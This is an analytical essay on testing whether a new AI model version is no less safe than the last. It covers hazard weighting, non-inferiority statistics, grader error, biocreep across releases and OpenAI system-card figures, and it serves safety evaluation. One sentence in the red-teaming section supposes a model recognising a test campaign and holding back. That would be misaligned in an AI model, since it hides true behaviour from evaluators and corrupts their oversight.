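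A worst-category score uses only the highest failure rate. In the example, harassment has the highest rate in both versions (tied with self-harm advice in the new one), so the rise in weapons help does not affect the score. The developer could instead divide each rate by a limit, the highest rate it would tolerate, so that the limits act as weights. With limits of 100 for harassment, 50 for self-harm advice, 50 for privacy and 5 for weapons, the worst result rises from 60% of its limit to 120%, and the new version fails. This score still depends only on the worst category, so a model could get worse in the other three without changing it.

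Adding up hazards also assumes that they don't make one another worse. The OECD cites experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together harmed plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. A model that encourages lonely users to depend on it and also gives bad self-harm advice could similarly be more dangerous than the sum of its two failure rates would indicate.

### How AILuminate grades models

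*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the AILuminate safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit. The benchmark grades chatbots on 12 hazards, ranging from child sexual exploitation to defamation. The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, and a group of language models labels each reply safe or unsafe under the benchmark's rules. The overall score is the percentage of replies labeled unsafe. Each hazard therefore has a weight of one-twelfth, and an unsafe reply about weapons of mass destruction counts the same as one about copyright.

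To turn the score into a grade, AILuminate compares it with a reference score:

| Grade | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of replies |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

The reference is the worse score of the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and are relatively open to download. Ghosh and colleagues take the worse score separately for the overall result and for each hazard. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* still describes this approach, with an overall grade that comes from the comparison with reference models and breaks down into grades for each hazard. MLCommons says a draft version for jailbreaks keeps the same grading logic.

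Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade to help non-specialists answer yes-or-no questions, including whether to release a system. Equal weights make the grade risky to use for that decision. Suppose the reference fails on 1% of prompts in every hazard, and a new model fails on 0.5% in each of the 11 hazards other than weapons. The new model could fail on almost 12.5% of the weapons prompts and still be Good overall, although its weapons grade would be Poor. Readers would have to check the hazard grades to notice the problem.

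The reverse can also happen, because the reference score is the worse of the two reference models' scores, both for each hazard and overall. Suppose one reference model fails on 2% of prompts in six hazards and never in the other six, while the second has the opposite pattern. The reference score is then 2% for every hazard but 1% overall. A model that fails on 2% of prompts in every hazard would be graded Good on each hazard and Fair overall.

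The grades are also too coarse to support a claim that a model is no worse than its predecessor. The Good band is so wide that a new version could give nearly three times as many unsafe replies and keep its grade. Ghosh and colleagues also expect the reference to improve over time, so an unchanged model could drop a grade. A developer that wants to compare two versions should use the percentages, measured with the same edition of the test.

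The benchmark's other limits affect the weights too. AILuminate counts each unsafe reply under the hazard of its prompt, even if a prompt about defamation produces help with a crime. Its automatic judges are more likely to mark a safe reply as unsafe than the reverse. AILuminate scores the reference models the same way, which reduces the effect on grades. MLCommons still warns of considerable variance between test results and actual behaviour.

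### Testing how much the weights matter

The OECD recommends two checks on any combined score. Uncertainty analysis shows how far the score can move when it is recalculated with other reasonable choices of indicators, scales, weights and averages. Sensitivity analysis shows which of those choices matters most. In the OECD's example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, Finland comes first whichever weights the analysts use, but South Korea is fifth with equal weights and second with weights from the analytic hierarchy process. A claim about Finland's position is therefore much safer than one about South Korea's.

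An AI developer could apply these checks to a comparison with the previous model. In the invented example, removing harassment from the list lowers the break-even weight for weapons from 8.75 to 3.75, so including it matters a great deal. The developer could also try every way of dividing 100 points among the four hazards. If every division is equally likely, the new version fails in only about 2% of them.

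That is weaker support for the new version than it looks, because it treats weapons help and harassment as equally likely to deserve the most weight, which hardly anyone believes. The new version fails in about 17% of the divisions that give weapons help at least half of the points. The percentage depends on which weights the developer considers plausible, so a sensitivity analysis can show how much disagreement about the weights matters, but not who is right. The OECD adds that even a robust score may not be sensible, since it may rest on a poor account of what it is supposed to measure.

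### Who should set the weights, and when

Choosing weights involves both factual questions, such as how many people an unsafe reply is likely to harm, and value judgments, such as how many privacy leaks are as bad as one injury. Experts are in the best position to answer the factual questions. Similarly, for an index of sustainable development, the OECD says that specialists should weigh the indicators within their field, but ordinary voters should decide how much economic, social and environmental questions count relative to one another.

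For AI models, biosecurity experts could estimate how much weapons advice adds to the chance of an attack, and a regulator could set the values after consulting the public. It should also consult people who don't use the model, since an attack could harm them too. This would be slow, and a majority might give too little weight to harms that mostly affect a minority, such as harassment of a small religious group. Developers know the most about how people use their models, but they gain from a release, so it would be better for them to supply the data than to choose the weights.

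When the weights are chosen matters as much as who chooses them. The "benefit of the doubt" method in the OECD's handbook gives each country the weights that make it look best. The method is attractive because no government can complain that its weights are unfair, since any others would have given it a lower score. In the OECD's example, Finland, the United States and Sweden tie for the top score.

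A developer that chooses weights after seeing the results can make total risk appear not to have risen by putting nearly all the weight on a category that improved. The claim that total risk has not risen can then hold even if every other category got much worse.

The developer should therefore publish the categories, scales, weights and method of averaging before it tests the new version. The weights could be ranges rather than exact figures. For example, the developer could state that a weapons failure counts between 5 and 500 times as much as a failure in any other category. In the invented example, the break-even weight of 8.75 lies inside that range, so the developer could not claim that the total was no worse. If the range had been 1 to 5, the claim would stand, but reviewers would know which assumption to challenge.

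Publishing the weights early doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer may already expect a weakness from how it trained the model and choose weights that make it count for less. Keeping the same weights for several releases makes this harder, as does having an outside body set them. The OECD considers constant weights reasonable for tracking changes over time, but says weights should change when the aim is to set priorities. If new evidence shows that a kind of failure does more harm than people thought, the developer should update its weights, compare the two models under both the old and new weights, and explain any difference in the result.

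## Whether tests can show that no category got worse

Per-hazard non-regression compares the true failure rates of two models, but a developer can only estimate those rates from a limited number of prompts. If a developer tested the same model twice on fresh prompts, the second failure rate in each category would be higher about half the time. With 12 categories, the second test would show no increase in any of them about once in 4,096 attempts, ignoring ties. A developer who applies the rule therefore has to allow for chance, and can do so in two very different ways.

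### Why "no significant worsening" is weak evidence

A developer could count a category as worse only if its failure rate rises by a statistically significant amount. Suppose it tests each version on 200 prompts and finds four failures in the old version and eight in the new one, a rise from 2% to 4%. Dividing the difference by its standard error, the typical size of the random error in it, gives a z of about 1.2. A test at the usual 5% level requires at least 1.645, so the doubling is not significant and the new version passes.

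The same data are compatible with a rise of up to 4.8 percentage points. If the true failure rate had doubled from 2% to 4%, a test of this size would miss the change about two times in three. In the invented example, failures on weapons prompts rise from 2 to 6 per 1,000. A developer who saw exactly those counts in 1,000 prompts per version would get a z of 1.4 and report no significant worsening. The developer would need about 3,100 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting the tripling.

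This standard also rewards developers for testing less. With only 50 prompts per version, a rise from one failure to four (2% to 8%) would pass.

Lee and colleagues' pattern for model updates uses this standard, which reverses the usual burden of proof in a safety case because a lack of evidence becomes a reason to accept the model. The pattern also requires the developer to keep its safety indicators within limits declared in advance. Lee and colleagues' marginal-risk pattern uses a stricter test, against a margin, which a developer could easily apply to updates as well.

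Small tests can also raise false alarms. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which examines models trained on their own output, describes a 10-prompt test in which the refusal rate fell by 10 points. This seemed to confirm earlier reports that such training makes models less safe, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts. Even the larger test, which covered nine categories and sampled each prompt four times, could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, so its results were not good evidence for or against a 10-point drop.

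### Testing against a margin

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new drug with an established one. They use a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the new drug is unacceptably worse and asks whether the data rule this out. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the same test for a candidate prediction model and a reference model on the same data. For one hazard category, with n prompts per version and measured failure rates p for the old version and p′ for the new one, it works as follows:

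1. Before testing, choose a margin m for the rise in the failure rate.
2. Test both versions and calculate the change, p′ − p.
3. Calculate the standard error of the change, SE = √[(p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)) ÷ n].
4. Calculate the upper confidence limit, (p′ − p) + 1.645 × SE.
5. Accept the new version in this category only if the upper limit is below m.

If the true rise is m or more, the new version will pass at most about 5% of the time. The table compares this test, using a margin of one percentage point, with the "no significant worsening" standard:

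| Prompts per version | Failures, old | Failures, new | Change (points) | Upper limit (points) | No significant worsening | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 4 | 0.0 | 2.3 | Passes | Fails |
| 200 | 4 | 8 | +2.0 | 4.8 | Passes | Fails |
| 2,400 | 48 | 48 | 0.0 | 0.7 | Passes | Passes |
| 20,000 | 400 | 480 | +0.4 | 0.6 | Fails | Passes |

In the first row the two versions did equally well, but 200 prompts are too few to rule out a rise of more than a point. Failing the margin test therefore does not prove that a model got worse. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents that must follow policies, reports four such failures in six comparisons and calls the result "an underpowering statement and not evidence of harm". A developer with such a result cannot yet claim that the model is no worse, but it can run more tests.

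In the last row, the new version is almost certainly worse but passes because the rise is small. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes the same case, in which a trial shows a drug to be inferior but the drug still meets the non-inferiority standard. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) warns that the term could mislead for this reason. Its *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005) points out that only a trial that shows the new drug to be better can show that it is not inferior at all. If two drugs are equally good, ruling out every degree of inferiority would take an infinitely large trial. Likewise, a developer can demonstrate strict non-regression only in categories that improved. In a category that stayed the same, it can show only that any rise was smaller than some margin.

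Much then depends on how the developer chooses the margin. The EMA says the margin should not depend on the size of the study, because a given difference is just as important when the study is small. AI researchers do not always follow this principle. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) sets its margin at no less than twice the standard error of the original model's score, so a noisier test gets a wider margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fixed a margin of two points in advance, and notes that this is about the smallest its comparisons could establish. It advises users to choose a smaller margin if a wrong action would be much worse for them than a human review. Neither paper is about releasing a more dangerous model, but a developer that used the first paper's method in safety tests could widen its margin by testing less.

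The EMA finds it hard to justify any margin when a treatment prevents death, since a margin amounts to a number of extra deaths that regulators will accept. It nevertheless argues that refusing all margins would be bad for public health. Until a trial finds a significant difference, the new drug might also be better than the old one, so keeping the old one carries a risk too. The agency suggests two ways around the problem:

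- Researchers can try to show that the new drug is better but accept weaker proof, for instance by testing at the 15% level instead of 5%. A developer could similarly ask for moderately strong evidence that help with weapons had fallen. An unchanged model would then pass only 15% of the time, so this suits a developer that aims to reduce the gravest hazards with every release.
- Researchers can use a margin that they could not otherwise justify if the drug has an important advantage elsewhere. This is a form of offsetting, but the EMA advises planning to prove the advantage in the same trial. A developer that wanted a wider margin on harassment because of gains on self-harm would likewise have to show that the gains were real.

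These guidelines mostly concern whether drugs work, and the FDA's explicitly excludes safety evaluation. But the method also applies to safety. Under the EMA's 2005 guideline, researchers can define safety margins, and the EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which is meant to replace it, lists "non-inferior safety" as an aim of such trials.

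### How many prompts it takes

The power of a non-inferiority test is the chance that a new version passes when it deserves to. If the developer wants 80% power and accepts a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin, the number of prompts needed per version is about:

n = 6.18 × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] ÷ [m − (p′ − p)]²

Here p and p′ are the true failure rates, and 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.84)², where the two numbers come from the two error rates. If both versions fail on 2% of prompts and the margin is one point, n is about 2,400 for each category. Drug trials customarily allow only a 2.5% chance of a false pass, which would raise n to about 3,100. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed.

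The number of prompts needed also depends heavily on the true change. About 940 are enough if the new version's true rate has fallen to 1.5%, but the developer needs about 10,900 if it has risen to 2.5%, which uses half of the margin.

Rarer failures call for smaller margins. If the margin is always half the old rate, the numbers are:

| Failure rate of both versions | Margin (points) | Prompts per version |
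|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 200 |
| 2% | 1 | 2,400 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 24,700 |
| 0.02% | 0.01 | 247,000 |

If a failure is ten times rarer, the developer needs about ten times as many prompts to show that its rate hasn't risen by 50%.

Public safety tests are much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight of them to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, which is as hard to detect as a rise from 0.5% to 1%. The power ranged from 15% to 59%, and was 23% for AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful prompts. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per version. For a failure rate of 8%, half of the tests were large enough. Kaur works for the research arm of a security company and assumed the failure rates, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

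A developer needs fewer prompts if it gives both versions the same ones and compares the results prompt by prompt, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. Prompts on which both versions get the same result then add almost nothing to the random error. Suppose again that each version fails on 2% of prompts. If half of those failures are on the same prompts, the developer needs about 1,240 prompts instead of 2,400. If three-quarters are, it needs about 620. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which paired analysis was several times more powerful than comparing averages. The reduction is smaller after a thorough retraining, because the new version may fail on different prompts.

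*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) used a paired test to compare how each model handled risky conversations with and without an added safety layer. It calculated that detecting a "small-to-moderate" effect would take at least 197 conversations per model. An effect of that size is a change from 50% to 60% near the middle of the scale, or a rise from 2% to 5.7% when failures are rare. The design made sense for finding an improvement, but a developer who used it to rule out regressions could miss a near tripling of a low failure rate.

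Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, which raises the number of prompts required because a model that fails on one version is more likely to fail on the others. Kaur gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the required number by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises from 2,400 to about 4,600.

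Developers who ignore this will underestimate their standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. If standard errors are that much too small, a test designed to have a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin would have a 16–26% chance of passing it.

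Repeating the same prompt helps only up to a point. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B each prompt 20 times with different random settings. A single reply matched the majority classification of the 20 for only 92.5% of prompts, and three replies raised this to 95%. More replies make the result for each prompt more reliable, but they don't show how the model handles other prompts. *Stateful CARS* had 90 paired runs, but these covered only 15 tasks, and two runs of the same model setup moved the score by 0.13 in opposite directions. Even with 50 replies per item, Xu and Wu had to class up to a quarter of the items in a comparison as inconclusive.

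### Many categories at once

Testing 12 categories instead of one creates different problems for the two standards. If none of the 12 has changed and the developer tests each for worsening at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Nearly half of harmless updates would therefore appear to have made some category worse.

With non-inferiority tests, a harmless update can fail in at least one category by chance. If each test has 90% power, the chance that all 12 succeed is 0.9¹², or 28%. At 80% power it is only 7%. To raise the overall chance to 90%, the developer needs about 99% power in every category. With failure rates of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, that takes about 6,300 unpaired prompts per category, or 76,000 in total, for each version.

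These figures assume that chance errors in different categories are independent. That is reasonable if each category has its own prompts, even if training tends to raise or lower the hazards together. A fault in a grader that scores all the categories could still make the errors correlated.

Statisticians usually deal with false alarms by making each test stricter. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here gives 0.4% per category. This brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5% but makes real regressions harder to detect. In the example with 200 prompts, the chance of detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% falls from 32% to 7%. This is the wrong tradeoff for a safety claim, because it protects the developer from false alarms but leaves users less protected from missed regressions.

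The margin test does not need such a correction if the new version must pass in every category, a result known as the intersection–union principle. Suppose that help with weapons has risen by more than the margin. The developer can then wrongly claim that every category is no worse only if the version passes the weapons test by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other 11 tests too can only make the false claim less likely. The same argument applies whichever category got worse, so the chance of a false claim is at most 5% however many categories there are.

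Drug regulators use the same reasoning. The FDA warns that false conclusions become more likely as researchers analyse more endpoints (measured outcomes) in one trial. But a draft of its guidance requires no statistical adjustment when every main endpoint must succeed. The exemption covers only the claim about all the categories together. A developer that passes eight of 12 tests and then advertises those eight as "no worse" has selected its claims after seeing the results, so it needs an adjustment.

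Other methods suit other purposes:

**False-discovery control** limits the expected share of false alarms among the categories that a developer flags as worse. In the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the developer sorts the 12 p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce each rise, from smallest to largest. It then compares the smallest with 5%/12, the next with 2 × 5%/12, and so on. If the two smallest are 0.003 and 0.007 and the rest are above 0.05, the method flags two categories. Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, flags only one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either correction to all the comparisons, not just those a user might want to report. These methods are good for deciding which categories to investigate first, but they do not show that the unflagged categories are safe.

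**Hierarchical models** treat the changes in all categories as related and pull each noisy estimate towards the average. Suppose failures fell by 0.5 points on average but rose by 2 points in one category, with a standard error of 1 point. If the true changes typically differ from the average by about 1 point, the model weights the category's own result and the average equally, and estimates a rise of 0.75 points. The upper limit for the category falls from 3.6 points to 1.9, so it would pass with a margin of 2 points. This method reduces false alarms and is often the best way to estimate many changes. But it offsets one hazard against another, because gains in other categories helped this one to pass. Anyone who rejects offsetting should not accept such a result for a grave hazard unless that category's own data also support it.

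**Testing in order.** The developer ranks the hazards in advance and tests them from the gravest down, each at the full 5% level, stopping at the first failure. The chance of making any false "no worse" claim is at most 5%, and the developer can still report the categories that passed before it stopped. The FDA describes strategies for grouping and ordering endpoints for similar reasons. However, the gravest hazards are often the rarest, so the developer may fail the first test and have to stop. To avoid this, it would have to use most of its prompts on that test.

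### Hazards too rare to count

If the true rate of unsafe replies to prompts about biological weapons rose tenfold between versions, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that neither version gave an unsafe reply when tested on 1,000 prompts.

Zero failures in n independent trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from setting the chance of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5%. For the 1,000 prompts, the limit is 0.3%. Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, where a perfect result on its 520 prompts is still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get that perfect result 59% of the time.

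A test with no failures can still show that the failure rate rose by no more than a fixed number of percentage points. If the new version has no failures in 3,000 prompts, its rate is below 0.1%, so the rate cannot have risen by more than 0.1 percentage points, whatever the old rate was. The same result cannot rule out a large proportional increase, because the old rate could have been one-hundredth of the new one. For rare hazards, a developer can therefore show more easily that a model is below a fixed ceiling than that it is no worse than its predecessor.

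For the rarest failures, tests can't establish even a ceiling on the failure rate. Kaur calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between a given failure rate and one half as high. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result on 100,000 prompts would not even halve the odds of the higher rate against the lower. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons hazard is that rare, but concludes that if one is, developers need other evidence instead of more prompts.

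Skilled attackers can provide some of that evidence. Suppose that a team of experts would succeed in 90% of its campaigns against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. In Kaur's example, it would take a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary prompts to provide as much evidence. If the team instead succeeded in 85% of its campaigns against a safe model, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than that one. The developer therefore has to know how often the team succeeds against models known to be safe or unsafe, and Kaur says that almost no developers report these rates. The result would also be less reliable if the model recognised the campaign as a test and held back.

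### Tests and graders that miss failures

Easy prompts and careless grading hide differences between two versions of a model, which makes it harder to show an improvement but easier to show non-inferiority. The EMA calls this a "crucial difference" between superiority and non-inferiority trials, and says that a non-inferiority result may be impossible to interpret if there are doubts about the trial's ability to detect differences.

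Drug researchers can check for this by adding a third group of patients who get a placebo. If the established drug does no better than the placebo, the trial could not have detected much difference between the established drug and the new one. An AI developer could add a version it knows is less safe, such as the copies with refusals removed that Gautam and colleagues used to check their scoring method. If the test cannot distinguish that copy from the previous model, a pass for the new version is not evidence that it is as safe. The developer could also test the same model twice to see how much its scores vary between runs.

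Most large tests use another AI model as the grader, and its mistakes have predictable effects. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe them with two numbers: the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of failures that the grader catches, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. The rate that the grader reports is then:

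reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

Suppose a grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe replies. If the true failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, the reported rate rises from 3.56% to 4.34%. Because this difference is only 0.78 points and the false flags add noise, the developer needs about 7,000 prompts per category instead of 2,400. It also has to reduce the margin on the reported rate to 0.78 points, since a one-point margin there would allow a true rise of 1.28 points.

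The more serious problem arises when the grader's error rates differ between the two versions. If the new version's unsafe replies are subtler and the grader catches only 60% of them, the same rise from 2% to 3% appears as a rise of less than 0.2 points. Adding more prompts would not correct this. Conversely, if the grader wrongly flags 3% of the new version's safe replies, compared with 2% of the old version's, the unsafe rate will seem to rise by about a point even if it hasn't changed. OpenAI suggested that something like this had happened with GPT-5.5.

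Feng and colleagues propose that people label a small sample of replies so that the developer can estimate the grader's two error rates. The developer then adjusts the pass mark for those error rates and makes it stricter to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. This method tests whether one model's failure rate is below a limit. To compare two versions, the developer would need human labels for replies from both, because the grader may make different mistakes on each.

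Checking the grader takes many more labels when failures are rare. In one of their main illustrations, people label 100 replies and the limit is a failure rate of 25%. At a failure rate of 2%, 100 random replies would contain about two failures, far too few to show whether the grader catches 80% of failures or 60%. The developer would have to label thousands of replies, or select suspicious ones and correct for the selection.

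The choice of grader also matters. Gautam and colleagues measured how often smaller graders gave a mild or passing grade to replies that a frontier model had graded as severe failures. The smallest did so 44% of the time and the larger ones about 10%. The frontier model did so 4% of the time when it regraded replies, so its grades were not a perfect standard. The larger graders differed from it mostly on how bad a reply was, and much of that kind of error cancels when two models are compared.

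### Testing a total instead

Global equivalence is easier to show than equivalence in every category, because it is only one claim. With 12 equally weighted categories and a 2% failure rate in each, a developer can test the average against a one-point margin with about 2,400 prompts per version, or 200 per category. Testing each category separately against the same margin at the same power takes 29,000 prompts per version, and the new version would still usually fail at least one test by chance.

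The less demanding test does not show whether the model gives more help with weapons, because a rise of almost 12 points in that category alone could stay within the margin.

Most of the saving in test prompts also disappears when the weights reflect severity. Suppose that all 12 categories have the same number of prompts. Help with weapons has a failure rate of 0.2% and a weight of 100, while each of the other 11 categories has a rate of 2% and a weight of 1. Weapons prompts then account for about 99% of the variance (the squared random error) in the total, so the developer has to measure the weapons rate almost as precisely as it would to test that hazard alone. A total is therefore easy to test mainly when it gives grave hazards little weight. The confidence limit covers only the random error from sampling prompts, not uncertainty about the weights.

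A developer who judges each hazard separately can claim at most, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on the test prompts rose by less than a stated margin in each listed category. Whether that holds for real users depends on how closely the prompts resemble their requests. Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known tests were about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of ordinary conversations. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

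A developer can reduce the testing this claim requires by giving only a few grave hazards their own margins and testing the rest as a combined total. If four separate tests each have 95% power, a harmless update would pass all four 81% of the time.

Outsiders could check either kind of claim if developers published the number of prompts and failures for each version and category. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one rate of harmful replies reported with exact counts of both prompts and failures. None of the reports showed how much the results for related prompts depended on one another, which a reader would also need to know to calculate a reliable upper limit.

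## What each rule permits over many releases

A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor can pass every comparison and still end up with a model whose hazards differ greatly from the first model's. How much they can differ depends on the rule the developer applies.

### A hazard that gets worse at every step

Suppose the developer in the invented example makes three more releases that continue the same pattern. The first two columns repeat the earlier figures, in failures per 1,000 test prompts:

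| Hazard category | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 40 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Self-harm advice | 30 | 20 | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| Privacy | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Help with weapons | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Unweighted mean | 23 | 15.25 | 12.75 | 11 | 10 |

With equal weights, all four updates pass global equivalence, although help with weapons becomes nine times as frequent. Per-hazard non-regression would have stopped the first update.

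On the earlier estimates of harm, the number of people harmed falls from about 100 a month to 28, which a defender of global equivalence can call a success. But an attack is now likely about every five years instead of every 42, and each release reduces other harms by less for the same rise in weapons help. The first update did more harm than good only if an average attack harmed more than 8,750 people. For the last update, that threshold is about 2,400. The decision therefore depends more and more on how many people an average attack would harm, which nobody knows well.

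If the weights stay the same and there is no margin, the total can never exceed its starting level. With equal weights, this limits weapons failures to 92 per 1,000, the sum of the four original rates. With the harm estimates as weights, weapons failures have no effective limit. If the developer eliminated the other three hazards, the model could help with every weapons request and still harm an expected 100 people a month, just under the original 100.2.

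### Weights that change between releases

Changing the weights removes even the guarantee about the total. Suppose a developer tracks two hazards and first counts harassment three times as heavily as self-harm advice. After the first update, new evidence persuades it to reverse the weights:

| Version | Harassment | Self-harm advice | Total, old weights | Total, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
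| 1 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 14 | 34 | 76 | 116 |
| 3 | 24 | 24 | 96 | 96 |

The first update passes under the old weights (80 to 76) and the second under the new ones (116 to 96), but version 3 is worse than version 1 on both hazards. If the developer kept switching the weights and repeating the same proportional changes, both failure rates would double in eight releases.

The second update fails under the old weights, so testing it under both the old and new weights would have exposed the problem. Comparing version 3 directly with version 1 would have exposed it under any weights.

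### Small losses that add up

A per-hazard non-regression rule prevents this drift only if it allows no margin. With a margin of one percentage point, a failure rate can rise from 2% to 12% over ten releases, even though each release passes as "no worse" than the last. A relative margin compounds, so with a 50% margin the rate can rise from 2% to about 15% in five releases.

The non-inferiority test described earlier makes the worst case very unlikely, since a version that is a full percentage point worse passes at most 5% of the time. Slower drift is more realistic. With 2,400 prompts per version, a rise from 2% to 2.5% passes about a third of the time, and with 10,900 it passes about 80% of the time. More precise tests therefore let a developer release versions that are worse by a larger share of the margin each time.

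Medical statisticians call this problem biocreep. If drug B is slightly worse than drug A but within the margin, and drug C is slightly worse than B, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that does nothing. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 trials to estimate how often this would happen. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and each of the other ten compared a new drug with the accepted drug that had the best estimated effect so far. A new drug had to keep at least half of that drug's effect.

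In the first trial, patients on the placebo died or fell seriously ill 1.5 times as fast as those on the drug. Everson-Stewart and Emerson called a drug ineffective if this ratio was 1.1 or less, and harmful if it was below 1. They ran 1,000 series for each combination of assumptions. The table shows the highest rates they found in any combination:

| Conditions | Series that accepted an ineffective drug | Series that accepted a harmful drug |
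|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls and researchers ignore uncertainty about the older drug | 48% | 36% |

When effects stayed constant, many combinations produced no biocreep, and larger trials made it rarer, though they helped less when the share of patients who could benefit kept falling. The series with biocreep tended to start with a trial that overestimated the first drug's effect, which made every later comparison too easy.

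Biocreep could also become much more common when new drugs resembled the current standard instead of coming from a fixed pool. In one case where they were slightly weaker than the standard on average, the share of series that accepted an ineffective drug rose from zero to 23%, even though the researchers had correctly allowed for uncertainty. AI updates are probably closer to this case, because developers usually build each version on the methods and data behind the last one.

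An AI model's safety can also change after its tests, for example when attackers discover a new jailbreak. But unlike drug researchers, AI developers can rerun the old model on today's tests. A developer that instead treats the old model's published score as exact repeats the mistake in the last row of the table.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in software that diagnoses disease. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update had to be better on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next.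 When each update only had to pass against the latest approved version, the combination of offsetting and a margin let both measures fall from about 79% to about 72%.

### When the best result becomes the standard

Strict per-hazard non-regression has the opposite problem. If no failure rate may rise, the lowest rate that any version reaches in a category becomes the limit for all later versions. This is desirable if the improvement is real and easy to maintain. But a version might have few privacy failures only because it refused almost every question about named people. Its successor would have to match that rate even after the developer fixed the needless refusals.

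A lucky test result can also become the standard. A model that fails on 2% of prompts should fail about four times in a test of 200, but it has a 9% chance of failing at most once. If it fails once and the developer keeps that score as the standard, an equally safe successor has a 9% chance of matching or beating it. Among ten equally safe versions, the chance that the tenth has the lowest measured rate is one in ten for a single category, ignoring ties, and one in a trillion for all of 12 independent categories. Retesting the old model alongside the new one prevents an old lucky score from remaining the standard, but the developer still needs a margin to allow for chance in the new test.

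If a rule allows no loss on a hazard, every model released after a perfect score must also have a perfect score. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant lists these scores for safe replies about extremism: 100% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 98.1% for GPT-5.2 Instant, 100% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 94.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Hate and graphic violence in OpenAI's cards

OpenAI's tests on hard conversations cover some of the same categories over several releases. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate. The October 2025 update raised the share of safe replies in that category from 78.0% to 79.1%, and in non-violent hate from 80.0% to 85.3%. The comparison ends in November, when OpenAI revised the test and reported hate as a single category.

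Three later cards give these shares of safe replies about hate for the Instant models:

| Card | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.7% | 80.2% | | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 95.9% | 85.1% | 86.8% | |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 92.3% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 82.7% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Figures are comparable only within a row. In the second row, GPT-5.3 improved on its predecessor by 1.7 points, so it passes per-hazard non-regression on hate, but it is 9.1 points worse than GPT-5.1. In the last row, the share of unsafe replies rose from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 17.3% for GPT-5.5, although one of the three steps was an improvement.

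The results in the GPT-5.3 Instant card resemble the invented example, with one category declining while another improves. OpenAI reports that the share of safe replies about graphic violence fell from 88.9% to 85.2% and then to 78.1%. Over the same releases, the share for non-violent illicit behaviour rose from 65.6% to 92.1%.

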